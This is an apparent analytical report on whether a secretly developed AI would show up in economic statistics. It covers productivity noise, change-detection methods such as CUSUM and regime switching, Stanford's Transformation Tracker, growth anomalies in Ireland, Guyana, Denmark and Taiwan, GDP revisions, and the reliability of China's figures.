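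*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates the value of AI's own work by treating the American AI sector as an island that imports electricity and human labour and produces AI services and new models. The paper estimates the sector's "AI GDP", the value of those products minus the imports, at about $250 billion in 2025, up about 145% in a year.

One estimate puts the quality-adjusted growth in AI service at more than 2,600%. It tracks the cheapest model at each level of test performance, where the price of a token fell about 35-fold a year. Models also came to use about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer, so the cost of a given piece of work fell about 16-fold. Spending on computing grew 2.4-fold, which implies roughly 39 times as much AI service in a single year.

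Very little of this reaches GDP. When a law firm buys AI services, the national accounts treat them as a cost of producing legal advice and count only the advice. Falling prices also keep the industry's revenue modest. If every improvement in quality had passed straight into final goods, it would have boosted real GDP by about four percentage points in 2025. Korinek and McKelvey call that an upper bound, and they do not claim that the omission materially changes today's headline figures. The blog Conversable Economist explains that the true effect could be much smaller because, beyond some point, a faster or cleverer model may be worth little more to its user. A law firm with 39 times as much AI does not have 39 times as many clients, so that objection seems right for most of today's uses.

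The productivity J-curve is a pattern in which official figures first understate productivity growth and later overstate it. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson developed the idea for technologies such as computers, which companies must reorganise to use well. Suppose a company's 100 employees make 100 machines a year, and it assigns ten employees to redesign its work around AI. The other 90 make 90 machines, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The redesign is a valuable asset, like a new building, but standard accounts do not count it as output. Later all 100 employees return to production and make 120 machines a year. Measured productivity is now a third higher than during the redesign, and the accounts attribute the entire gain to productivity, although part of it is a return on the uncounted asset.

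For earlier technologies, the three economists found that the underestimate could last well over a decade and add up to more than 10% of productivity. Researchers at the San Francisco Fed similarly wrote that an AI boom may "only become clear in retrospect" (Fortune, 2026). Weak figures are therefore poor evidence against an AI effect. But a theory that predicts weak figures now and strong ones later can fit almost any data for years, so it is little help in deciding whether a particular movement came from AI.

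### The view from inside a laboratory

Google DeepMind had much better information for detecting AI's effect than any outside economist, because it knew how its staff used AI and could measure the models they built. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more computing power and investment.

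A steady rate of progress could still depend on AI, because progress might have slowed without it if discoveries are getting harder to find. In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. So even people with full access to the records find it hard to measure how much AI speeds up AI research. An outsider who sees only the finished models would find it much harder, and could easily mistake a larger budget for a secret research system.

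### Whether a hidden AI would be harder to see

If known AI is this hard to find in the statistics, a hidden AI should be even harder to find, though it might be far stronger than anything on sale.

Korinek and McKelvey's figures help show how much stronger it would have to be. They estimate that the United States had about 10.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and assume that half of them served users. Revenue from those services came to about $164 billion, or $31,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a hidden project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would bring in about $15 billion, or 0.08% of a $20 trillion economy. The earlier table gave 1.9% because it assumed that each chip does the work of 15 people worth $50,000 each, or $750,000 per chip. The true figure may lie in between, because users often gain more from AI than they pay for it.

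By the same estimates, public AI had about 11 times as many chips serving users as the hidden project has in total, so the hidden model would need to do about 11 times as much useful work per chip to match public AI's output. A model a year or two ahead of its rivals could probably do that, because the cost of a given piece of AI work has been falling about 16-fold a year, though some of that fall comes from newer chips, which a secret owner may not be able to get.

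Even so, a hidden AI as capable as public AI would not stand out in the productivity figures. The quality-adjusted output of American AI rose about 24-fold in each of 2024 and 2025, but official total factor productivity growth slowed in both years. Companies had access to far more AI than they had learned to use. A secret owner would face the same problem with fewer users, because each additional firm given the model would increase the risk of a leak. Those firms would still have to retrain their staff and reorganise their work.

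The analyst would also lose the best available test, which is to compare industries by their use of AI. Luck, Syverson and the Kansas City Fed could do this because they had some measure of which industries used AI, but nobody outside a hidden project would know which industries to compare. The analyst would also have to subtract the effect of public AI first, and economists disagree about whether that effect is close to zero or a large part of the 1.1-point rise in annual productivity growth since 2022. Even the earlier table's generous estimate for 500,000 hidden chips, 0.9 points of extra growth for two years, is smaller than that rise.

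The objection has more force if the hidden AI can do something that public AI and human experts cannot. Developing a secret catalyst, like the one in the earlier example, would take few users and few chips. It would have little effect on national productivity, but other chemists could notice that a product was better than its maker should have been able to produce.

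## How long a change in growth takes to detect

A change in a country's growth rate takes a long time to detect because growth figures also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the trend, and this variation is called noise. By comparison, other chemists might notice a surprisingly good catalyst within months. Detection delay is the time between a real change and the point when an analyst can identify it in the data with a stated confidence. It depends mainly on how large the change is compared with the noise, though an analyst can shorten it by accepting more false alarms.

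### How many quarters a change needs

*Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006) measured the noise in American labour productivity. Growth had averaged 2.3% a year since the late 1940s, but the quarterly figures, converted to annual rates, typically differed from their average by nearly 4 percentage points (the standard deviation). In 43% of quarters, productivity either fell or grew at an annual rate above 5%. A single quarter of 6% annualised growth is therefore very weak evidence that anything has changed.

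Averaging several quarters reduces the noise, but slowly. If each quarter's noise is independent of the last, the average of n quarters has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of one quarter. With σ at 4 points, the average of four quarters still varies by 2 points and the average of sixteen by 1 point. Statisticians use this to calculate how many quarters they need to detect a given change:

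n = (zα + zβ)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of quarters after the change and δ is the size of the change in percentage points. The term zα sets how far above normal the average must be before the analyst declares a rise, and a value of 1.645 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. The term zβ adds a margin that sets the chance of catching a real rise, called the test's power, and a value of 0.842 makes that chance 80%. Chalmers' *Calculation of sample sizes with normal distribution as a model*, a university handout, gives the version for detecting falls as well as rises, but an analyst looking for a hidden AI mostly cares about rises.

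The two z terms add to 2.487, which squared is about 6.18. Multiplying by σ², which is 16, gives 99. A one-point rise in growth therefore takes 99 quarters to detect, or almost 25 years. A 1.6-point rise takes 39 quarters, a five-point rise takes 4 and a ten-point rise takes 1. Because δ is squared, a change half as large takes four times as long to detect.

The formula assumes that the analyst knows the earlier average exactly, but the analyst always has to estimate it. If the estimate comes from the 96 quarters between 1973 and 1996, when American growth was slow, the added uncertainty means that a 1.6-point rise takes 65 quarters to detect. The test never reaches 80% power for a one-point rise, however long the analyst waits, because 96 quarters are too few to estimate the earlier average precisely enough.

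Assuming that quarters are independent probably makes the wait look too long. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) notes that the standard deviation of yearly growth is about as large as the changes in trend of the 1970s and 1990s. If σ equals δ, the formula gives about six years, compared with almost ten from the quarterly calculation. Some of the quarterly noise evidently cancels out within a year.

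The amount of noise also changes, and an analyst can't count on it being low in the years that matter. Kahn and Rich (2003), in *Tracking the New Economy*, found a standard deviation of 4.19 points from 1948 to 1973, 2.99 from 1974 to 1995 and 2.53 after that. At 2.53 points, a one-point rise takes 40 quarters to detect and a 1.6-point rise takes 16. But the pandemic caused such extreme swings that economists who updated Kahn and Rich's work estimated their model without any data after 2019.

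Extra growth from a hidden AI may end long before the analyst has enough data to detect it. The earlier estimate for 500,000 hidden chips was 0.9 points of extra growth for two years, provided the owner used all of them in the ordinary economy. By the formula, detecting a rise of that size takes 122 quarters of data, but the extra growth lasts only eight. Even an analyst who knew which eight quarters to test would detect the rise only 16% of the time, or 26% with the lower noise of the late 1990s. Waiting longer would not help, because growth would have returned to normal and the later quarters would dilute the unusual ones.

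### Watching without a starting date

In practice the analyst doesn't know when the owner of a hidden AI will start using it, and so has to check each new figure as it comes out. Repeating a 5% test on fresh data every quarter would produce a false alarm about once every five years. Quickest change detection is the branch of statistics that deals with this problem, and its standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For a rise in growth it works as follows:

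1. Choose the normal growth rate μ, the smallest rise worth detecting δ and the noise σ.
2. Give each new quarter a score of (δ/σ²) × (growth − μ − δ/2). Growth above the midpoint between the normal rate and the raised rate scores positively, and growth below it scores negatively.
3. Add the score to a running total. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen threshold.

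The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio. The ratio is how many times more probable the figure is if growth has risen than if it hasn't. Suppose normal growth is 1.5% and the analyst is looking for a one-point rise. The midpoint is 2% and δ/σ² is 1/16, so a quarter with 6% growth adds 0.25 to the total and a quarter with −2% growth subtracts 0.25. Without the reset in step 3, decades of ordinary growth would push the total far below zero, and a real rise would then take years to bring it back to zero.

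If growth has really risen by one point, the total climbs by only about 0.03 a quarter on average. In general it climbs by δ²/2σ². *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a survey of the field, identifies this average climb as the quantity that governs the trade-off between delay and false alarms. Gary Lorden, an American statistician, worked out the trade-off in 1971. If γ is the average number of quarters between false alarms, the delay is approximately

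delay ≈ log(γ) / (δ²/2σ²)

The detection delay is roughly log(γ), the threshold that the total has to reach, divided by how fast the total climbs. If γ is 400 quarters, or one false alarm a century, log(γ) is about 6. The delay is about 192 quarters for a one-point rise in growth and 8 quarters for a five-point rise.

The estimate of 192 quarters, or 48 years, is too long. Lorden's result applies to extremely large γ, and 400 is not large enough for it to be accurate when the change is small. A threshold of 6 would give a false alarm about once every 17,000 quarters. Lowering the threshold to about 2.5 gives one every 400 quarters and shortens the delay a great deal. A more exact approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives a delay of 59 quarters for a one-point rise and 6 for a five-point rise.

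| Rise in annual growth | Fixed test with known start date | CUSUM, Lorden's approximation | CUSUM, Siegmund's approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 99 quarters | 192 quarters | 59 quarters |
| 1.6 points | 39 quarters | 75 quarters | 33 quarters |
| 5 points | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | 6 quarters |
| 10 points | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 2 quarters |

The fixed-test figures are the times needed for an 80% chance of detecting the change, while the CUSUM figures are average delays at a rate of one false alarm per century. With either method, an analyst would notice a ten-point rise within months but might need decades to detect a one-point rise.

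A better method would not shorten the delay much. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that he proved that, to a first approximation, no method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM as false alarms become very rare. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives the same expression as a lower limit on the delay for any kind of change, replacing δ²/2σ² with a general measure of how different the data look before and after. The delay is therefore limited by the information in one noisy series. To detect a small change sooner, an analyst has to find less noisy data, watch other series as well or accept more false alarms.

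Watching more countries lengthens the delay. If an analyst runs the same method on 50 countries, each with one false alarm a century, the group will produce a false alarm about every two years. To keep the whole group to one a century, γ has to be 20,000 quarters for each country. By Siegmund's approximation, the delay then increases from 6 to 11 quarters for a five-point rise and from 59 to 174 quarters for a one-point rise.

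### How long economists took in practice

The United States has had two large changes in productivity growth to compare with these calculations. Kahn and Rich estimate that growth was close to 3% a year from 1948 to 1973, 1.5% from 1973 to 1995 and about 3% again from 1996. Economists agree on those dates only in hindsight, and the 1973 slowdown went unrecognised for many years. Policymakers overestimated how fast the economy could grow and kept interest rates too low, which many economists think contributed to the double-digit inflation that followed.

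Edge and colleagues traced what officials believed at the time about trend productivity growth. The Council of Economic Advisers, which advises the US president, estimated it at 2.8% in 1970, 2.4% in 1974 and 2.1% in 1977. It lowered the estimate to 1.5% only in 1979, about six years after the slowdown began.

Forecasters were again slow to recognize a change in growth in the 1990s. The council's estimate was 1.2% in 1995 and still 1.3% in early 1999, then jumped to 2.0% in 2000. The average in a survey of professional forecasters rose from 1.7% to 2.4% that year. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chair of the Federal Reserve, put the trend at 1.1% in 1997, when the boom had already begun. Part of the reason was that the rise did not show in the first published data, which statisticians later revised.

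Edge and colleagues found that a very simple rule describes how these forecasters changed their minds:

new trend estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (this year's growth − old estimate)

A forecaster who believes trend growth is 1.5% and then sees a year of 3.1% growth raises the estimate to about 1.7%. If growth stays at 3.1%, the estimate moves 46% of the way to 3.1% after five years and 70% after ten. This updating rule closely matched the survey forecasts, including in the years when they turned up or down.

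This learning was slow but reasonable. The weight of 0.115 comes from an estimate of how much the trend moves compared with the noise, and it is close to the best weight if that estimate is right. Edge and colleagues also tried 0.219, nearly twice the weight. With that weight, the estimate of the trend would have fallen from 2.8% to 1.3% between early 1974 and early 1975. But it would also have fallen from 2.4% to 1.9% in 1971 and recovered to 2.8% by 1973, before the real slowdown had started. Someone who used the faster rule to look for hidden AI would get the same kind of false signal from every recovery from a recession.

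### What consumption and pay add

Kahn and Rich shortened the delay by looking at more than productivity. They assumed that trend growth is always in one of two regimes, which they estimated at 2.9% and 1.3% a year, with a small chance of switching in any quarter. Their model uses the data so far to calculate the probability that the economy is in the high-growth regime. This method, known as regime switching, doesn't require anyone to specify in advance when a switch happened.

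The model uses three series that should share a trend: output per hour, real pay per hour and real consumption divided by hours worked. According to standard growth theory, all three grow at the same rate in the long run, because workers' pay follows what they produce and people spend more when they become permanently richer. A fourth series, hours worked with the trend removed, helps the model separate booms and recessions from lasting changes. Much of the short-term noise differs between the series, so a change in the shared trend is easier to detect early.

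Kahn and Rich then reconstructed the data available each August from 1997 to 2000. By 1998 the probability of high growth had risen distinctly, and by 1999 it nearly matched the estimate made with hindsight. They concluded that the model would have given a first sign within a year of the change and a conclusive one within two. Kahn and Rich's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (Cleveland Fed, 2025) reports that the model also detected the 2005 slowdown within about two years.

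The fixed test needs 39 quarters to detect a rise of 1.6 points, so two years seems very fast. Much of the improvement comes from the extra series. When Kahn and Rich used only productivity and hours, the probability was still around 0.5 about six years after growth had picked up. Adding either pay or consumption made a big difference, and pay helped somewhat more. As a rough guide, three equally noisy, independent series would cut 39 quarters to 13. The real series help less because they share some errors, such as those in the price index used to remove inflation.

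Some of the improvement has other causes. Productivity figures were less noisy in the late 1990s, and at that level of noise the fixed test needs only 16 quarters. The two-year delay is also counted from 1997, the model's date for the change, although average growth had been higher since 1996. In the 2003 version of the test, the probability reached 0.69 with data through 1998 and passed 0.95 only with data through 1999, nearly four years after the start of 1996. Kahn and Rich also estimated the two growth rates from the whole period, including the boom the model was meant to detect, though they got similar results when they re-estimated the rates year by year from 1997.

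The extra series also brought more false alarms. The estimated probability of a return to high growth reached 0.72 in 1977, 0.82 in 1986 and 0.67 in 1992, but with hindsight it is 0.10 or lower for all three dates. The version with only productivity and hours produced fewer false alarms. Someone who waited for a probability of 0.9 before acting would have ignored all three, but would not have recognised the boom until early 1999. Another false alarm came in 2005, when weak pay growth suggested a slowdown that later data temporarily removed. Stock prices might be expected to react faster, but they were so volatile that they mostly made the estimates jump around.

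Pay and consumption may be less useful for finding a hidden AI. They helped in the 1990s because productivity gains reached workers, who spent the money. A hidden AI's gains would go first to whoever controls the chips. If a state used the extra output for its armed forces, neither pay nor household consumption would have to rise, and their weakness would count as evidence against a change in the trend in the model. Households also can't spend more in expectation of a boom they know nothing about. The model would probably still work if the gains spread through ordinary firms.

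These methods can be uncertain even when nobody is hiding anything, as recent American data show. In January 2025 Kahn and Rich's model gave a 41% probability of high growth, which a revision to the accounts had raised considerably. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) used a different regime-switching model with data up to the end of 2025, and gave a probability of 57% from labour productivity and 21% from total factor productivity. The Productivity Institute was more confident in its *Q1 2026* (2026), which put the trend at 2.5% and described the case for a revival as stronger.

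The San Francisco Fed also ran its model on data ending in 1997, to see how the previous boom would have looked while it was under way. The probabilities were rising then too, with the one for labour productivity again ahead of the one for total factor productivity, but neither was conclusive. The bank takes this as a reason for cautious optimism, though the economy also looked promising in 1986 and no boom followed. The fixed test suggests that detecting an increase as large as the 1.1 points seen since 2022 takes 82 quarters, or 33 at the noise level of the late 1990s. Fewer than 20 have passed, so it isn't surprising that economists still disagree.

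### Stanford's tracker as a working detector

The Transformation Tracker, run by a research group at Stanford University, is the nearest thing to a working detector of economic anomalies from AI. It looks for explosive growth driven by publicly known AI, but its method could in principle apply to hidden AI as well. It grew out of a 2021 paper in which the economist William Nordhaus proposed six tests for an approaching "economic singularity", a period when advances in computing make growth accelerate rapidly. He concluded that it was not near.

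The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) keeps three of Nordhaus's six tests: whether productivity growth is rising, whether owners of capital are getting a larger share of income, and whether computers and software make up more of the capital stock. The lab dropped his test of how easily capital can replace labour because estimates are hard to keep consistent, and his test for productivity growth missing from the official accounts because nobody regularly estimates it. It also dropped his test for a rising ratio of capital to output because it judged the direction too uncertain to be useful. A boom might first raise that ratio, as companies buy machines before they automate enough work to produce much more, and later lower it as each machine produces more.

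With additions such as interest rates and energy use, the tracker has twelve indicators, all for the United States. It processes each one in the same way:

1. It adjusts the series so that a rise always points towards transformation. For shares, which can't go below 0% or above 100%, it uses the logarithm of the share divided by the remainder.
2. It fits a straight-line trend to data that typically run from 1997 to 2019. The deviations from the line follow an autoregressive model, meaning that each deviation depends partly on the ones before it. This allows for the fact that good and bad years tend to come in runs.
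3. It simulates many artificial histories from the fitted model and fits the model again to each of them. This technique, called a bootstrap, shows how uncertain the fitted trend is.
4. It simulates the years after 2019 from each refitted model, holding the trend flat at its 2010 level.
5. It compares the latest one-year average of the real data with the simulated range. A value from the 80th to the 95th percentile counts as mild evidence of transformation, and the 95th percentile or above as strong evidence. A value at or below the 20th percentile counts as contradictory, and anything else as neutral.

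The table gives the ratings of 1 July 2026.

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of private business capital |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing and similar equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research capital; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

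The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) rated seven indicators neutral, three mild and two strong as of May, and the lab concluded that there was "no decisive evidence of transformation". Real interest rates were neutral in an earlier release of the tracker and are now mild, although the lab still describes them as "elevated but not decisively outside of the historical distribution".

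That verdict seems right, partly because we should expect some ratings above neutral by chance. Even if nothing unusual were happening, each indicator would have a 20% chance of reaching the 80th percentile, so we would expect two or three of the twelve to be rated mild or strong at any time. If the indicators were independent, there would be a 46% chance that at least one was rated strong. Six are now above neutral, which is more than chance would usually produce, but several overlap (software, for example, counts in two of them).

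Holding the trend flat from 2010 also explains the two strong ratings, because any series that had been rising steadily for decades will eventually leave the simulated range. The lab describes both strong indicators as continuing a historical upward trend. It held the trend flat on purpose, because it considers a long rise in capital's share to be evidence of a gradual transformation. To search for a hidden AI, it would be better to extend the old trend forward and look for a recent break from it.

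The productivity indicators don't have this problem, but they can only detect large changes. If quarterly noise is 4 points, a one-year average varies by about 2 points. Labour productivity growth would have to be roughly 1.7 points above normal to count as mild evidence and 3.3 points to count as strong. With the lower noise of the late 1990s, the cut-offs would be about 1.1 and 2.1 points. These figures ignore uncertainty in the fitted trend, which would raise them. A hidden project that added 0.9 points would usually leave the indicator neutral.

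### Running the tracker on another country

Such a detector is easier to build for the United States because it publishes so much data. Real interest rates come from inflation-protected government bonds, which many countries don't issue. Measuring equipment and software requires a statistics office that estimates the value of each kind of capital separately. To calculate capital's share along supply chains, analysts need detailed tables of what each industry buys from the others. For a country that publishes less, an outside analyst might have only output, hours worked and energy, and in some countries hours are poorly measured.

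Less frequent data would matter most for large changes. A one-point rise takes decades to detect with either yearly or quarterly figures, so yearly ones are almost as good. A ten-point rise would show up in a single quarter of American data, which is published within the next quarter. In a country that publishes productivity figures only once a year, an analyst could wait more than a year to see the same rise.

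The flat 2010 trend would be a bad choice for a country whose growth has been slowing. China's economy grew by more than 10% in 2010 and by about 6% in 2019. If a hidden AI raised growth from 6% to 9%, growth would still be below its 2010 level, and the tracker would not count it as evidence of transformation. Extending the downward trend would eventually make ordinary growth look like an anomaly, because a straight line that falls by 4 points in nine years reaches zero before 2035. Someone would have to decide how fast a maturing economy should slow down, and reasonable economists could differ by more than a point a year.

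An analyst can start from published estimates of other countries' trend growth. The Bank of Canada (2026) annually updates its staff's estimates of potential output growth around the world, including the trends in productivity and labour supply. Its global figure is just above 3% a year, which includes a boost from companies adopting AI tools. That boost would help an analyst subtract declared AI, but it is a forecast. If it is half a point too low for a country, that country will seem to have half a point of unexplained growth every year, and more data will only make the analyst more confident in the mistake.

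## False alarms in national accounts and export figures

An analyst who detects a jump in growth still has to find its cause. In the past dozen years, Ireland, Guyana, Denmark and Taiwan have all reported figures that would look suspicious to someone searching for a hidden AI, but each had another cause.

### Four jumps and their causes

In July 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office announced that GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015. Its first estimate, in March, had been 7.8%, according to Chapman (2016) in The Independent. In a press statement, *Ireland’s Economic Growth Figures* (2016), the office described the increase as unprecedented among the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

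Most of Ireland's growth came from multinationals that had moved patents and other intellectual property there. Suppose an Irish subsidiary sells a device for $100. A contract factory in Asia charges $30 to make it, and the subsidiary pays a $60 royalty to a sister company that owns the patent, so Ireland's GDP includes only the remaining $10. If the group moves the patent to Ireland, the royalty stops and Ireland's GDP includes $70, although nobody has made or sold anything more. Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2016), added that aircraft leasing companies had brought in planes that earned large fees but needed few workers.

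Taken alone, the rise in output per worker looked like what a secret AI might produce, which is much more output from roughly the same workforce. Khder et al. confirm that neither employment nor new physical capital rose to match. But current rules count patents as capital, so the capital figures jumped too, and an analyst could attribute much of the growth to that capital. The OECD (2016) notes that under older rules GDP would have risen just as much, but the accounts would not have shown the scale of the intellectual property behind it. Connolly (2017), of the Irish statistics office, discusses such results as unintended consequences of the rules. The same rules could mislead an analyst looking for a company's hidden model, because the company can book the profits in a country where it does no research.

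The cause of Guyana's growth is easier to check. The country began pumping oil at the end of 2019, and by late 2023 its economy had tripled in size, with growth of 62.3% in 2022 alone (IMF, 2023). The IMF's *Guyana 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) puts growth at 43.6% in 2024. Crude production rose 58% that year, from 142.3 million to 225.4 million barrels, and the oil sector's real output rose 57.7%. Oil companies and tanker trackers count barrels independently of the statistics office, so an outsider can confirm the cause without relying on the GDP figure.

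Guyana's growth looks abnormal even without the oil. The rest of the economy grew by 13.1% in 2024, about nine percentage points above the average of the decade before oil, because the government was spending oil money on roads and other public works. These indirect effects are much harder to measure than oil production, and a hidden AI's contribution could easily be smaller than the error in estimating them.

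Denmark is the closest match to what a hidden AI might do, because its growth came from a scientific product. Worldwide sales of Novo Nordisk's diabetes drug Ozempic and obesity drug Wegovy have boomed. Statistics Denmark's *Medicinalindustri drivkraft bag høj BNP-vækst* (2026) attributes 2.3 points of the country's 3.9% growth in 2024 to the drug industry. Output per hour in that industry rose by more than 57% between 2022 and 2025. Across the whole economy it rose by 3.1% a year, or 1.3% without the drug industry. The industry therefore added about 1.8 points a year to national productivity growth, more than the 0.9 points that the earlier table gave for 500,000 hidden chips.

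Danish growth was also erratic. GDP fell 1.8% in the first quarter of 2024, partly because drug production dropped, according to preliminary figures reported in Fortune (2024). *Danish Central Bank Raises GDP Forecasts Through 2025 on Pharma* (BNN Bloomberg, 2023) reports that the central bank suspected activity outside the country was distorting the numbers, especially in pharmaceuticals. There was no need to suspect a secret cause, because Novo Nordisk publishes its sales and millions of patients know its drugs. But the national accounts would look the same if a hidden AI had invented Wegovy.

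Taiwan's growth came from selling AI hardware. Its economy grew by 8.63% in 2025, its fastest rate in 15 years, and forecasters expected growth to slow in 2026. The table shows what happened to their forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Taiwan's statistics agency | 3.54% |
| December 2025 | Average of twelve institutions | 3.39% |
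| February 2026 | Taiwan's statistics agency | 7.71% |
| August 2026 | Taiwan's statistics agency | 11.05% |
| November 2026 | Taiwan's statistics agency | 13.28% |

The December average comes from the Taiwanese central bank's *Taiwan's Economic Growth Forecasts by Major Institutions*, in which the highest forecast was 4.5%. Focus Taiwan (2026) and Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan ups 2026 GDP growth forecast to 11.05%, a 39-year high* (2026) reported the February and August revisions, and EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026) reported the latest one. These forecasters knew about the AI boom and were still wrong by almost ten percentage points. Similarly, a year earlier, Academia Sinica (2025), Taiwan's national academy, raised its 2025 forecast from 2.93% to 7.41% in five months.

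An analyst who had used the December forecasts as the normal rate would have found an anomaly more than three times as large as the one expected from 1.5 million hidden chips. The anomaly would have been easy to explain, because American cloud companies publish what they spend on servers and foreign customs agencies record the servers arriving. EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026) adds that suppliers to the AI industry received most of the gains. But the case shows that a forecast can be a poor measure of what known causes can do, because forecasters can badly underestimate a cause they know about.

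Fast growth is also common in countries that are catching up with richer ones. China's GDP grew by at least 7% in every year from 1992 to 2015, and by at least 10% in eleven of those 24 years, according to *National Accounts*, a series on the St. Louis Fed's FRED database. A rule that treated 10% growth as a sign of hidden AI would have flagged China in those eleven years, long before any AI could have contributed. Analysts therefore have to compare a country with its own past, but this can also cause false alarms, since Ireland, Guyana and Taiwan all departed from their own past trends.

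### How far the first figures move

Statistics offices publish growth figures before they have all the data, then correct them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) releases its first estimate of quarterly GDP about a month after the quarter ends, a second and third at one-month intervals, and further updates as tax records and business censuses come in. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, compared the early estimates for 1999 to 2022 with the latest ones. They used the mean absolute revision, which is the average size of the change whether it goes up or down:

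mean absolute revision = average of |latest growth rate − early growth rate|

The mean absolute revision to the first estimate of annualized real GDP growth was 1.21 percentage points, more than the 0.9 points a year expected from 500,000 hidden chips. Revisions to some components are far larger, averaging 4.7 points for growth in equipment and intellectual property, where spending on AI would appear.

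The average revision was zero, however, because upward and downward revisions cancelled out almost exactly. Their standard deviation was 1.56 points. If revisions in different quarters were independent, the average over eight quarters would have an error of about 0.55 points. American revisions therefore make a two-year gain of 0.9 points harder to see, but they matter much less than ordinary economic fluctuations, which are two or three times as large. BEA (2023) also found that early estimates get the direction of change right 95% of the time.

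BEA (2026) reports that its early estimates are improving. The average change between the first and third estimates was 0.52 points from 2000 to 2024, and it has more than halved since 2010–2014. These changes cover only the first three months, and the larger ones come later. For American states, whose economies are often the size of a small country's, the average revision was 1.92 points.

Revisions can be bigger in a small country with few sources of growth. Denmark first reported growth of 1.9% for 2023, all of it from the drug industry, as Zawya noted at the time. By March 2026 Statistics Denmark had cut the figure to 0.6%, before raising it to 1.1% in June.

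China's largest GDP revisions come from its economic census, held about every five years. The first three censuses raised GDP by 16.8%, 4.4% and 3.4%, according to China Services Info, and the fourth raised GDP for 2018 by 2.1%, according to Gulf Today (2024). The latest raised GDP for 2023 by 2.7%. The National Bureau of Statistics of China (2024) attributes 1.6 percentage points of this to better coverage of businesses and 1.1 to a new way of valuing the housing that urban residents live in. That revision added about $460 billion, more than the $375 billion a year that 500,000 hidden chips might add.

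Census revisions resemble the effect of a hidden AI because both raise the level of output once. An analyst who compared China's old output figure for 2022 with its revised figure for 2023 would see more than two points of growth that never happened. Careful analysts wait for the statistics bureau to revise earlier years too, but *China raises its estimate for the size of its economy in 2023* (ABC News) reported that the bureau gave no figure for the effect on 2023 growth when it announced the change. In the same revision, the bureau raised its estimate for services by about 6% and lowered its estimate for manufacturing, mining and construction by 1.4%, so an analyst using the original figures would have overestimated the sector where a hidden AI's engineering work would probably appear.

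### Whether to believe China's growth figures

Corrections like these rely on statisticians trying to get the number right. Many economists doubt that they do in China, the country that other parties to an AI treaty would most want to watch. Local officials have collected much of the data, and their careers have depended partly on meeting growth targets. In 2018 Binhai, a development zone in Tianjin, admitted that it had overstated its 2016 GDP and cut the figure by about a third.

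The best-known estimate of how much local exaggeration has distorted China's GDP is *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts* (2019), by the economists Wei Chen, Xilu Chen, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Zheng Song. For years the provinces' GDP figures added up to more than the national total, because the national statistics bureau knew that the provinces exaggerated and corrected for it. The economists argued that the exaggeration got worse after 2008 while the correction stayed about the same size. They replaced the reported output of industrial and retail firms with estimates based on value-added tax, which firms have little reason to overpay. This lowered estimated average growth from 2008 to 2016 by about 1.7 percentage points a year.

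Others reached different conclusions. Hunter Clark, Maxim Pinkovskiy and Xavier Sala-i-Martin used satellite images of night-time lights to weight various Chinese indicators, and estimated that growth had been at least as high as the official rate. Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Miao Liu used household budgets, since families spend a smaller share of their income on basic food as they get richer. They found that official figures understated consumption growth in the 1990s and overstated it in the 2000s, which made the economy look steadier than it was.

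The San Francisco Fed built its China Cyclical Activity Tracker from eight Chinese indicators, including electricity, rail freight and retail sales. Its designers chose them because they matched what China's trading partners said they had sold to it, and Beijing cannot alter foreign customs records. The designers concluded that Chinese statistics had become more reliable over time. But the tracker measures whether activity is above or below its trend, so it can't show whether the trend itself is 5% or 3%. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated growth of 2.4% to 2.8% for 2024, while the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Announcement of the National Bureau of Statistics on the Final Verification* (2025) left the official rate at 5.0%.

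A constant exaggeration would do little harm to a search for hidden AI, because the analyst looks for changes. If a country always adds two percentage points to its growth rate, a real jump still stands out. An exaggeration that grows or shrinks is the danger. If the four economists are right, China's figures gained 1.7 points of false growth after 2008, as much as American productivity growth gained in the 1990s boom. Nobody saw a jump because real growth was slowing at the same time. Officials who smooth the figures could likewise remove a real gain from a hidden AI without knowing that the AI exists.

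Satellite measurements of night-time lights can be used to check official GDP figures for almost any country. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez found that autocracies report more GDP growth than democracies for the same increase in brightness. Assuming lights follow real activity equally well in both, he estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by as much as 35%, so true growth of 3% would be reported as about 4%. The gap was absent while countries were poor enough to qualify for cheap development loans, when reporting higher income could have cost them money. This makes manipulation a more convincing explanation than some difference in how autocracies use light.

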